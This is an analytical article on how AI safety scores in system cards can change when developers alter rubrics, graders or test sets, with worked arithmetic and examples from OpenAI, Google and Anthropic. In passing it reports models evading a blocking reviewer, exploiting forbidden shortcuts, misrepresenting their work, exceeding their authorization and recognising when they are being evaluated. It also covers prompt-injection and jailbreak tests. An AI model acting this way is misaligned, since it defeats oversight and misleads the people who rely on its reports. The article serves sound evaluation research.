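# Designing AI safety metrics that developers cannot quietly improve by changing the measurement

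## How a safety score is produced and what can change it

AI developers test their models for safety before release, and the large ones publish the results in a system card, or model card. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, describes these cards in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. The format goes back to a 2019 proposal for documenting machine-learning models. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original template had no dedicated place for safety tests and did not prescribe how to link each result to its test, prompts and metric. Developers have largely decided these matters themselves.

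A card typically sets a new model's scores beside those of earlier models, and readers take a higher score as a sign of a safer model. The developer usually wrote the test, ran it, graded the answers and chose what to count, and it can change any of these steps before the next card. A published score can therefore go up while the model stays the same or gets worse.

### One score from start to finish

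OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers one of the models behind ChatGPT. The model scored 0.878 on a set of conversations about self-harm, and its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 0.884.

The safety score starts with a set of test conversations that OpenAI built to resemble difficult ones from real use, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The model under test receives a conversation and writes the next reply. OpenAI runs it without the finished product's extra safeguards to see how the model behaves on its own.

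A grader then compares the reply with a rubric, the written rule that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. A grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. For the factual-error tests in the same card, OpenAI uses an AI model with web access. In the self-harm test, the rubric is OpenAI's own policy on what its models may not produce. Each reply either breaks the policy or does not, and OpenAI calls the resulting metric "not_unsafe".

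In the last step, OpenAI divides the number of replies that passed by the number graded. The table in the card gives the resulting share but not the number graded. If the set held 500 conversations, 439 passes would produce 0.878 and 442 would produce 0.884, so the gap between the two models would be three conversations.

OpenAI checked such gaps with a McNemar test, which uses the cases where two models received different verdicts to assess whether chance could easily explain the imbalance. Chance could easily explain the gap for self-harm, but not the drops for gore (0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (0.857 to 0.806). The score for hate fell further than the score for sexual content, from 0.904 to 0.827, but the change was not statistically significant, which suggests that the hate category contains fairly few conversations.

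### The model and the instrument

Everything between the model's behaviour and the printed number makes up the *instrument*: the test cases, the conditions of the test, the rubric, the grader and the counting rule. A safety score is then a function of two things, and it helps to write it that way:

S(M, I)

where M is the model and I is the instrument. System cards tend to print the score beside the model's name, and the instrument drops into a footnote or out of sight.

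How much the instrument matters is visible in the GPT-5.5 Instant card itself, which contains three self-harm scores for the same model.

| Self-harm test | What OpenAI counts | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations from production | Final replies that do not break policy | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Simulated conversations with an adversarial user | All of the model's messages that do not break policy | 0.924 | 0.913 |
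| Combined text and image requests | Outputs that do not break policy | 0.993 | 0.982 |

GPT-5.5 Instant scores 87.8%, 91.3% or 98.2% for safety on self-harm, depending on how it is measured. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only one cannot infer the others.

Much smaller changes can also move a score. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) cites experiments in which reordering the answer choices or adjusting the white space in a prompt shifted a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Those experiments measured accuracy, not safety, but safety scores may also depend on formatting, since every safety test has to present its questions in some format.

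### Separating the two changes

Suppose a developer tests model M1 with instrument I1, and later tests a new model M2 with a new instrument I2. The published change in score is S(M2, I2) − S(M1, I1). Because both the model and the instrument differ, this number alone cannot show which of them caused the change.

The way out is a third measurement: the old model under the new instrument, S(M1, I2). Subtracting this quantity and adding it back changes nothing, and regrouping the terms gives

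S(M2, I2) − S(M1, I1) = [S(M2, I2) − S(M1, I2)] + [S(M1, I2) − S(M1, I1)]

The first bracket measures the change in the model, because both of its terms use the same instrument. The second keeps the model fixed and varies the instrument.

Suppose the old model scores 90% on the old test and the new model scores 94% on the new one. The developer reports a gain of 4 points. Then someone runs the old model on the new test, and it scores 95%. The new model is slightly worse than the old one, since it scores 1 point lower on the same test (94 − 95 = −1). The reported gain came entirely from switching to an easier test, which raised the old model's score by 5 points (95 − 90 = +5).

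OpenAI's self-harm figures show how easily this could happen. GPT-5.5 Instant scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on every test in the table. But a developer could have published the older model's production score (88.4%), switched to simulated conversations for the newer model (91.3%), and announced an improvement of 2.9 points. The identity splits that apparent improvement into a model change of −1.1 points and an instrument effect of +4.0 points. OpenAI instead ran both models on both tests and published all four scores, which makes this calculation possible.

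One can also split the total change using the new model's score on the old test, S(M2, I1). The model change is then 87.8 − 88.4 = −0.6 and the instrument effect is +3.5, which still add up to 2.9. The two splits differ because the change of test did not affect both models equally, so "the" instrument effect is a slightly loose term whenever a new test suits one model better than another. Here both splits agree on the sign, which is usually what a reader most wants to know.

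The arithmetic is simple, but the third number, the old model's score on the new test, is hard to get. Outsiders often lack the new test and, after a while, the old model too. Scoring one model on both the old and new tests is called an overlap run, and often only the developer can do one.

### What makes a change quiet

A change of instrument is *quiet* if the developer does not disclose it, or discloses it without publishing enough for a reader to recover the two brackets at least roughly.

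The second half of that definition covers more cases than the first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. The warning is candid, but it leaves readers no way to compare Astra with a model missing from the new tables. OpenAI supplies comparison scores for the models that do appear there, so for those models the change in measurement is not quiet.

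Later the same month, OpenAI reported in the card's change log that it had revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. The entry omits the earlier scores, so a reader without a saved copy of the card's first version cannot tell from the entry whether the correction raised or lowered them.

A safety score can change without anyone intending it. Gilda and Gilda built their own software for testing AI agents and found that two of its components, written in different programming languages, had incompatible ways of passing on a verdict, so the software recorded every failed script as a success. Routine software tests and inspection of the output both missed the fault, and they found it only by combing through the database. They also had to revise the format of their results 13 times in five weeks, and they warn that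 without explicit version numbers, analysis scripts compare scores from incompatible versions without any error message. This evidence comes from one small system, but the faults are ordinary, and a score inflated by accident misleads readers as much as one inflated on purpose. The definition of "quiet" therefore depends on what a reader can recover, whatever the motive.

### Why developers have to change their tests

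Forbidding all changes to a test would make its scores less reliable. Tests contain errors, as the HealthBench correction shows, and developers should fix the ones they find. Test questions also leak into the training data for later models, and a model trained on the answers scores well without being any better. Drawing on earlier work, Gilda and Gilda estimate that a fixed public test stays useful for six to twelve months. Other tests become saturated, meaning that recent models all score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish between them.

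What a safety test needs to measure also changes over time. When a developer rewrites its policy on what a model may say, scores based on the old rubric reflect rules that no longer apply. Attackers also find new methods. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its system card for Sonnet 5 that it had updated its multi-turn tests, which run over several exchanges, to keep pace with new threats and adversarial behaviour.

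Rubrics sometimes reward the wrong thing, such as length. On HealthBench, longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so a developer could raise its score by making the model wordier. OpenAI began correcting for this in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. It makes no adjustment for a 2,000-character answer, subtracts 2.99 points for each additional 500 characters, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

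The correction shrank GPT-5.5 Instant's lead over GPT-5.3 Instant from 3.0 points to 1.8, but widened its lead over the older and wordier GPT-5.1 Instant from 0.1 to 1.8. Readers can see this because OpenAI published the scores with and without the correction, along with the average answer length, for all four models in the table. A developer can thus make a substantial change to a scoring rule, even one that happens to favor its new model in one comparison, and still let readers see the effect.

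### Why a few points matter

Safety scores influence decisions about release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that day that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The tests concerned alignment, or whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work to the user.

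Alignment tests can stop a model even earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced tests that could block the model's use inside the company.

In the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI gave up a planned launch over a bad result. This is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that a developer will always find some way to pass its own tests. Developers also publish other unflattering results. For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had.

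OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, had also run the tests and set the passing threshold, and Jain's quoted statement included neither the scores nor the threshold. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit but objected that such a decision should not rest with a private company. When a model narrowly fails, the developer has an incentive to reconsider whether the test was too strict, because retraining is slow and may not work. Sometimes the test was too strict, but to outsiders, correcting it looks the same as loosening a sound test so that the model passes.

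Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. A developer whose target is S(M, I) can reach it by changing either M or I, and changing I is usually easier.

Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 published results on 635 AI benchmarks, which cover far more than safety. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In about half of the cases where several organizations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. These differences can arise without cheating, because different settings produce different scores. If only the developer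 has reported a score, and its settings are missing, it could be several points away from what someone else would have found.

### Design aims and their limits

Three properties would make it harder for a developer to improve a score by changing how it is measured. A scoring rule is *monotone* if the developer cannot improve the published result by unilaterally changing the measurement. A record is *append-only* if new entries can be added but no one can remove or alter old ones without detection. A score is *externally anchored* if it depends on at least one test, reference point, timestamp or record that the developer does not control.

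Keeping a test unchanged, logging every run and having an outside body hold the records all protect the comparison between one score and another, but they don't show that the test measures the right thing. If the test was badly chosen, a developer could take all these steps for years and produce a reliable record of scores that are irrelevant to safety.

Safety scores also do not show that a model behaves the same way in use as it does under test. OpenAI cautions in both of its cards that error rates on its difficult conversations do not represent ordinary traffic. On simulated conversations about emotional reliance, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963, down from its predecessor's 0.995, though OpenAI found that the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments with the model, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of testing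 gave different results.

The problem is harder when a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI tracks how often GPT-6 Astra reasons, in its written chain of thought, about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publishing the Astra card, the company added to its list of limitations that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated. If a model behaves better because it has recognized the test, S(M, I) can accurately describe its behavior during the test and still be a poor predictor of its behavior with users.

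## Changing the rubric or the grader

A developer that has saved a model's answers can change the model's safety score without running it again, either by using a different grader or by giving the same grader a different rubric. The new score describes the same behavior, so only I has changed in S(M, I).

The rubric defines what counts as a violation. If a developer's policy used to forbid all detail about drug doses and now allows it in a medical setting, some answers no longer count as violations, and the violation rate falls even though the model's answers haven't changed. Investigators in a medical trial can get a similar effect by moving the threshold at which a patient counts as improved. Changing the grader keeps the same definition but changes the errors made in applying it. A short formula gives the effect of those errors on the score.

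### How grading errors enter the score

Let p be the true violation rate, meaning the share of answers that really break the rubric. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of those violations that it catches. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

observed violation rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are violations, so the true violation rate is 5%. Grader A catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of safe answers. Grader B catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%.

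| Per 1,000 answers | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 50 | 45 | 35 |
| Safe answers flagged, out of 950 | 38 | 9.5 |
| Observed violation rate | 8.3% | about 4.5% |

Switching from A to B nearly halves the published rate, and not one answer has changed.

The developer could even defend the switch as an improvement. Grader A makes 43 mistakes per 1,000 answers (5 missed violations and 38 false alarms), while B makes about 25, so the developer could truthfully say that its grader had become more accurate overall. But B misses three times as many violations, which makes the safety test worse at finding unsafe answers.

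Most of the drop comes from false alarms, which fall by 28.5 per 1,000 answers, while violations caught fall by 10. When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate applies to nearly every answer and sensitivity to very few, so a small change in the false-alarm rate outweighs a large change in sensitivity. Even a perfectly safe model would show a violation rate of 4% under grader A.

Changing the grader can also hide the fact that a model has got worse. Say the next model violates the rubric 6% of the time, and the developer has moved to grader B. The new model's observed rate is 0.06 × 0.70 + 0.94 × 0.01, or about 5.1%. That looks like an improvement of 3.2 points over the 8.3% in the old card. Running the old model through grader B would have given 4.5%, showing that the new model is slightly worse.

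With both error rates in hand, anyone can undo the distortion by solving the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives (8.3 − 4) / (90 − 4) = 5% for grader A and (4.45 − 1) / (70 − 1) = 5% for grader B.

Measuring the grader's error rates is laborious, because estimating sensitivity requires reading answers that the grader passed to find the violations it missed. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains about 50 violations if the true rate is 5%. If the grader catches 45 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a margin of error of around eight points either way. General agreement with human raters is easier to report but less useful, since it mixes missed violations with false alarms. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI names the older model GPT-4o as its grader for a test of gender stereotypes and cites earlier evidence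 that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with human ones. Naming the grader at least lets readers of the next card check whether OpenAI has replaced it.

### What a shared grader fixes

If a developer runs two models through the same grader, the formula gives

difference in observed rates = difference in true rates × (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

When the same grader scores two models, false alarms add the same floor to both scores, and it cancels out in the comparison. If the grader flags violations more often than safe answers, it ranks the models correctly but shrinks the gap between them. A true difference of 5 points appears as 4.3 under grader A and about 3.5 under grader B. The preserved ranking is the main reason to prefer comparisons within one card to comparisons across cards.

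The errors cancel only if the grader makes the same ones on both models, and it might not. If a new model's harmful answers are more politely worded, and the grader is more likely to rate polite answers as safe, then its sensitivity falls for the new model only. An overlap run won't catch that, so somebody has to read the answers.

Changing the grader distorts ratios more than differences. Suppose an old model's true failure rate is 8% and a new model's is 1%, a ratio of 8. A grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would report 8.1% and 1.9%, a ratio of 4.3. If the false alarms are eliminated, the reported ratio rises to 8. A developer that advertises its progress as "so many times fewer failures" can therefore roughly double the multiple through a legitimate fix to its grader, removing a 1% false-alarm rate.

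Tests that allow many attempts magnify grading errors further. OpenAI reports a worst-case score for its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It warned in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that when attackers get many tries, the grader as well as the model has to be robust to every jailbreak scenario. For example, if an attacker gets 15 tries and the model fails when the grader flags any of them, even a model that never slips can fail. If the grader's errors are independent, that model would fail 14% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 46% of the time with a rate of 4%.

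GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on this test than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI published the result anyway, described it as "directional rather than definitive", and expected the comparison to change as it improved both the test and its models. That description is fair for an unfinished test, but a better score for the next model will be hard to interpret unless OpenAI also runs GPT-5.5 Instant on the improved version.

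### Two versions of OpenAI's alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on two versions of the same tests, 19 days apart. GPT-5.6 Sol was the predecessor OpenAI compared with GPT-6 Astra.

One of OpenAI's alignment tests measures how a model responds after an automated reviewer blocks an action. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it tries something similar again or works around the reviewer. In the Astra card of September 3, OpenAI reported a 5% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 22, it added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had tested with "slightly updated versions" of five alignment tests. In that appendix, it reported a 7.3% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

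Another of the five tests gives the model very hard security problems and makes a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in 55.4% of cases in the original version and 59.6% in the update. OpenAI ran this test without its production safeguards and picked the hardest problems, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

| Test | Model | September 3 | September 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
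| Respecting a reviewer's refusal | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 7.3% |
| Respecting a reviewer's refusal | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |
| Leaving a forbidden shortcut alone | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| Leaving a forbidden shortcut alone | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0% |

These shifts of 2.3 and 4.2 points appear to be instrument effects, but OpenAI did not explain what it had updated, and the update may have caused only part of them, or none.

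Chance could plausibly explain these changes. A model can behave differently each time it attempts a task, so two runs of an identical test will rarely give identical scores. OpenAI's text does not give the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, the move from 5% to 7.3% would need about 840 per version to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the move from 55.4% to 59.6% would need about 1,060. On the reviewer test, the published rates of 5%, 7.3% and 0.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and of 4.3% and 0.3% for its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna, are all consistent with 300 attempts per model, though also with larger numbers. With 300 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed 15 times and then 22 times, and chance would produce a gap that large between a quarter and a third of the time.

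OpenAI may also have changed what it counted. On the shortcut test, the September 3 text reports how often GPT-5.6 Sol "mounted a substantial attack", while the September 22 text reports how often it "attempted to exploit" the shortcut. An attempt is a lower bar than a substantial attack. If the new wording reflects a change in the rubric, the rate should rise even if the model's behavior stayed the same. It is just as possible that OpenAI only reworded the sentence and the rubric did not change.

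On the reviewer test, the rate of more serious failures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup, stayed at 0.3%. The entire increase came from milder failures, most of which OpenAI says were retries of a similar command. The grader has to judge whether two commands are similar enough to count, so a slightly stricter grader would produce this pattern. However, 0.3% might be a single case, so the lack of change in serious failures is weak evidence.

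The model may also have changed slightly. OpenAI notes in the card that its comparison figures for released models may come from later versions of them.

Whatever the cause, OpenAI handled the most important part well. It disclosed that it had updated the tests, ran Astra again on the new versions, and left the September 3 figures in the main text so readers can compare the two sets. Astra scored zero both times and ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol on either version, but the size of its lead depends on the version. On the reviewer test, the lead grew from 5 points to 7.3 only because the older model's score got worse. Once a new model has reached zero, any change to the test that worsens its predecessor's score makes the progress look larger. I see no sign that OpenAI intended this, and a single sentence on what it had changed would have answered most of the questions above.

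For two of the other updated tests, both about honesty, OpenAI's text gives ratios instead of rates. In the September 3 results, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra. In the September 22 results, it did so nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. Readers cannot tell from these ratios whether GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra, because the comparison model and the test both changed, and a small drop in false alarms could also have doubled the ratio.

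### Correcting HealthBench for length

OpenAI explained its length correction for HealthBench far more fully. To set the size of the penalty, OpenAI ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, measured how the score rose with length, and fitted a straight line. As a formula, the correction is

adjusted score = raw score − c × (average length − 2,000) / 500

where c is the penalty for 500 extra characters: 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a version built around the work of clinicians.

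GPT-5.5 Instant's HealthBench answers were on average 198 characters longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's, and the formula deducts about 1.2 points for that extra length. The deduction removes two-fifths of the gain OpenAI could otherwise have claimed for its new model.

The same rule helped OpenAI four months later. OpenAI's figures in the Astra card show that GPT-6 Sol writes much shorter answers than GPT-5.6 Sol and that the correction improves its score for this reason.

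| Comparison | Test | Change in average length | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.3 Instant | HealthBench | +198 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant against GPT-5.3 Instant | HealthBench Professional | +490 | +6.9 | +5.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol against GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench | −787 | −8.5 | −3.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol against GPT-5.6 Sol | HealthBench Professional | −1,655 | −4.6 | +0.3 |

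On HealthBench Professional, the correction turns a fall of 4.6 points into a rise of 0.3. The May card is good evidence that OpenAI did not design the rule to improve GPT-6 Sol's result, because it contains the same values of c, published when they reduced OpenAI's claimed gains. OpenAI also printed the raw scores and average lengths both times, so readers can ignore the correction, or choose a larger c if they think it is too weak.

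The adjusted scores still call for caution. A straight line penalizes a useful extra paragraph as heavily as padding. OpenAI also estimated the slope from its own models, and other companies' models may gain more or less from longer answers. The line may not hold for very short answers either. GPT-6 Sol averaged 977 characters on HealthBench, which OpenAI acknowledges is below the range it used to calibrate the penalty. About 6 of the model's 53.2 adjusted points are therefore a credit for brevity extrapolated from longer answers.

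In a second change that is easier to overlook, the May card used an updated implementation of HealthBench, and OpenAI recomputed the scores of its earlier models. Readers can compare the four models in that table with each other, but not with HealthBench scores from older cards, which came from a different implementation.

### Google's relative scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports automated safety results only as differences from the previous model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. The differences are +0.10% for text safety, +0.11% for safety in other languages, and −0.33% for answers about images. Google says that it used "improved evaluations", with refined automated grading and updated test questions, and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

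A difference of this kind is the first bracket of the identity in the previous section, S(M2, I2) − S(M1, I2), if Google ran both models through the improved tests, as its wording implies. Readers need this number most, and a change of test between cards cannot inflate it in the way that grader B made the worse model look better above. In this respect, Google's format is safer than a list of scores alone, which readers may compare with those on last year's card.

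However, the format omits the violation rate itself. A one-point rise could take a model from 1% to 2%, which doubles the number of violations, or from 30% to 31%. Readers also cannot tell how much the improved evaluations changed the results, because Google does not publish any model's score on both the old and new versions.

Readers also cannot judge whether the differences are larger than chance, because Google gives neither the number of answers nor a margin of error. If about 1% of answers were violations, Google would need roughly 76,000 independent answers from each model to establish a difference of 0.10 percentage points.

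The February card showed direction only by color, with improvements in green and regressions in red, so anyone who copied the figures into a spreadsheet lost that information. Google had fixed this by August, when it labeled each row "lower is better" or "higher is better". But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the cards for two successive models in Google's cheaper Flash line, still reported only differences.

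| Test | Better direction | 3.7 Flash against 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash against 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | Lower | +1.17 points | −0.4 points |
| Multilingual safety | Lower | −0.48 points | +5.4 points |
| Image-to-text safety | Lower | No change | 0.0 points |
| Tone | Higher | −0.47 points | +0.2 points |
| Unjustified refusals | Lower | +0.84 points | +1.1 points |

Adding the columns to get a drop of about 4.9 points in multilingual safety from 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash is valid only if the September tests would have shown the same gap between 3.6 and 3.7 as the August tests did. A new grader alone could change that gap, because it multiplies every true difference by the difference between its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. New questions could change the gap by more.

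Google may not have altered the tests between those two cards. The sentence about improved evaluations is the same in February, August and September, so readers cannot tell from it when a change happened. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index dates the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to July 21, August 13 and September 2. With three models in six weeks, each measured against the one before, a slow decline could continue across several cards without any single difference looking alarming. Unjustified refusals rose in both of the later cards, and both times Google described them as low. They may well be low, but readers cannot check without a published level.

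The same goes for the 5.4-point rise in multilingual violations. Google DeepMind deserves credit for disclosing it in the text as well as the table, but described it as a slight regression. That description is reasonable if the earlier rate was 40%, but not if it was 2%, because violations would then have nearly quadrupled.

Google also has people read the answers that its automated tests flag. It reports that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious", which groups the grader's mistakes with milder real violations. False positives are the second term in the formula, and if they make up most of the flags, the published differences partly reflect how often each model sets off a false alarm.

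Reading only the flagged answers removes false alarms from the count but doesn't add the violations that the grader missed. With grader A from the earlier example, reviewers would clear the 38 false alarms and confirm the 45 violations, for a rate of 4.5%. The true rate is 5%, because the grader missed five violations. With grader B, the same review would give 3.5%. To find the missed violations, Google's reviewers would also have to read a random sample of the answers that passed.

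## Retiring, replacing and merging tests

A new rubric or grader changes the score on a test. If the developer drops the test instead, the next model gets no score on it, so readers can't compare the two models on that test. The loss is easy to overlook because a results table can still look complete with a row missing.

### What a removal does to an average

Suppose a developer runs five safety tests, scored from 0 to 100, and publishes their average.

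| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 91 |
| B | 95 | 96 |
| C | 90 | 91 |
| D | 86 | 87 |
| E | 70 | 71 |
| Average of all five | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| Average without E | 92.5 | 91.25 |
| Average without A | 85.25 | 86.25 |

Dropping test E, the old model's lowest score, raises that model's average by 4.5 points. In general, removing a test with score s from a set of k tests with average m changes the average by (m − s)/(k − 1), so removing any test with a below-average score raises the average. If the developer drops E between one card and the next, readers see 88.0 and then 91.25, a gain of more than three points for a model that is slightly worse overall.

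Dropping test A turns a 0.8-point fall in the average from the old model to the new one into a 1-point rise, because the new model fails A nine times as often as the old one did (9% against 1%). The developer can reasonably call A saturated, since the old model scored 99 on it. Dropping it also seems to go against the developer's interest, because it lowers the old model's average by 2.75 points. A developer that retired A in good faith before training the new model would not know about the fall.

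A verbal summary, like an average, depends on which tests it includes. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-6 Astra card that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations, but "all" can only mean the ones OpenAI still runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a numerical aggregate. The model gave harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, down from 97.46% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic traced the drop mainly to two areas, illegal substances and disordered eating. Removing those two areas would probably have eliminated most of the drop in the total.

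### What a merger conceals

Merging two categories keeps every test case but loses the separate results. Suppose a developer has 200 conversations about hate and 300 about harassment.

| Category | Conversations | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 200 | 90% | 80% |
| Harassment | 300 | 85% | 93% |
| Merged | 500 | 87.0% | 87.8% |

The merged score improves slightly while failures on hate double from 20 to 40. Neither the merged row nor a significance test on it would reveal this increase.

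### OpenAI's disallowed-content tests

Between August 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI replaced, extended, merged and renamed its tests for disallowed content (content its policies forbid). The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes results for two sets of tests. Recent models had scored close to perfectly on the older set, the Standard evaluation, so OpenAI called it "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing it. Its harder successor, Production Benchmarks, is the set of multi-turn conversations that OpenAI later used to test GPT-5.5 Instant.

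The results in that card support the replacement. On the Standard set, OpenAI commented on only two small differences between models and judged neither statistically significant. On the Production Benchmarks, it found that gpt-5-main, its fast successor to GPT-4o, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content failures to be low severity, and the company said it would work on improving both categories.

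That promise would have been hard to check nine months later, because the GPT-5.5 Instant card of May 2026 has no separate row for either category. These were the two scores that most needed watching. The table has one row for hate, one for sexual content and one for sexual content involving minors. These broader rows may well include the old cases, and there's no sign that OpenAI rearranged them to hide anything.

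OpenAI explained one of the changes in that card. It had merged "harassment" into "hate" because the two categories overlapped, which is a sensible reason, since counting a conversation twice distorts the results. The table gives the merged score for four successive models, so the trend within the row is sound. But the merged score doesn't show how each category changed. It fell by 7.7 points for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was not statistically significant. If the two categories were equal in size and harassment did not change, hate would have fallen by about 15 points. Harassment could equally have fallen while hate did not change, or both could have fallen a little. OpenAI could have settled this by reporting the two scores separately one last time.

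OpenAI handled a name change better in the same card. It renamed its "violence" category "gore" and stated that the underlying test was the same. Without that note, readers might have thought the old series had ended just as the score dropped significantly.

OpenAI also introduced new test sets in an addendum to the GPT-5 card, including one on emotional reliance, to compare the August version of ChatGPT's default model with the version it launched on October 3. By the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI was calling the Standard set one of its "earlier" evaluations. The Astra card renames the main metric from "not_unsafe" to "safe completion rate" and expands its definition to cover the model's actions as well as its output.

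After so many changes, OpenAI is right to warn in the Astra card that older scores "should generally not be considered directly comparable". The public record of disallowed-content scores consists of short series, each covering a few models, and readers have no reliable way to compare scores across them.

### Replacements built from old failures

A developer that replaces a saturated test needs harder cases. The obvious source is the old model's mistakes, which OpenAI used for the Production Benchmarks. Such cases make the test more informative, but they also bias the first comparison between the old and new models in the new model's favor.

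Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe. Each fails on 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, but they share only 40 of those failures. The developer then makes a new test from the old model's 100 failures. If both models repeat their earlier behavior, the old one passes 0% of the new test and the new one passes 60%. A test made from the new model's failures would reverse the result.

Real models vary from run to run, so the effect is usually milder, but both companies acknowledge it. In the Astra card, OpenAI uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat its earlier models, and it says it therefore expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which guards against Astra having practiced on them. But that attacker also targeted older models, so the prompts still put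 those models at a disadvantage. Anthropic gives a similar warning about a prompt injection test, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The attacks came from a competition in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the targets, so Anthropic says Gemini's result is not directly comparable with the others.

### Saturated tests of attacks and dangerous skills

OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests in the Astra card, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. The scores it had published for the connectors test in May bear this out:

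| Model | Share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.2% |

The last three models are indistinguishable on this test. But GPT-5.1 Instant, the model just before them, failed on 44% of the attacks, so the test can expose a serious weakness.

The replacement tests come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and scores on them are already close to the maximum. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI called the second result saturated, one generation after introducing the tests. A score near 100% can still be informative, as the first result shows. The share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. At that level, a test's ability to distinguish between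 models depends mostly on how many attacks it contains.

Anthropic announced in its Sonnet 5 card that it would stop reporting Agent Red Teaming (ART), a prompt-injection benchmark on which Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It replaced ART with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and also ran several older Claude models on it. Anthropic estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, so the new test still distinguishes between models.

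Anthropic also dropped CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, and added two harder tests of hacking skill. On one, CyScenarioBench, Opus 5 completed 33.7% of the challenges and the more capable Mythos 5 completed 47.0%, leaving ample room for higher scores.

CyberGym measures hacking ability, so a high score means that the model can do more damage, whereas a high score on the other tests, such as those for prompt injection, is good news. When a developer retires a saturated test of a dangerous skill, it removes the most alarming result from the table. Here the removal is harmless because the two replacements measure more advanced attacks and Anthropic reports their results in full.

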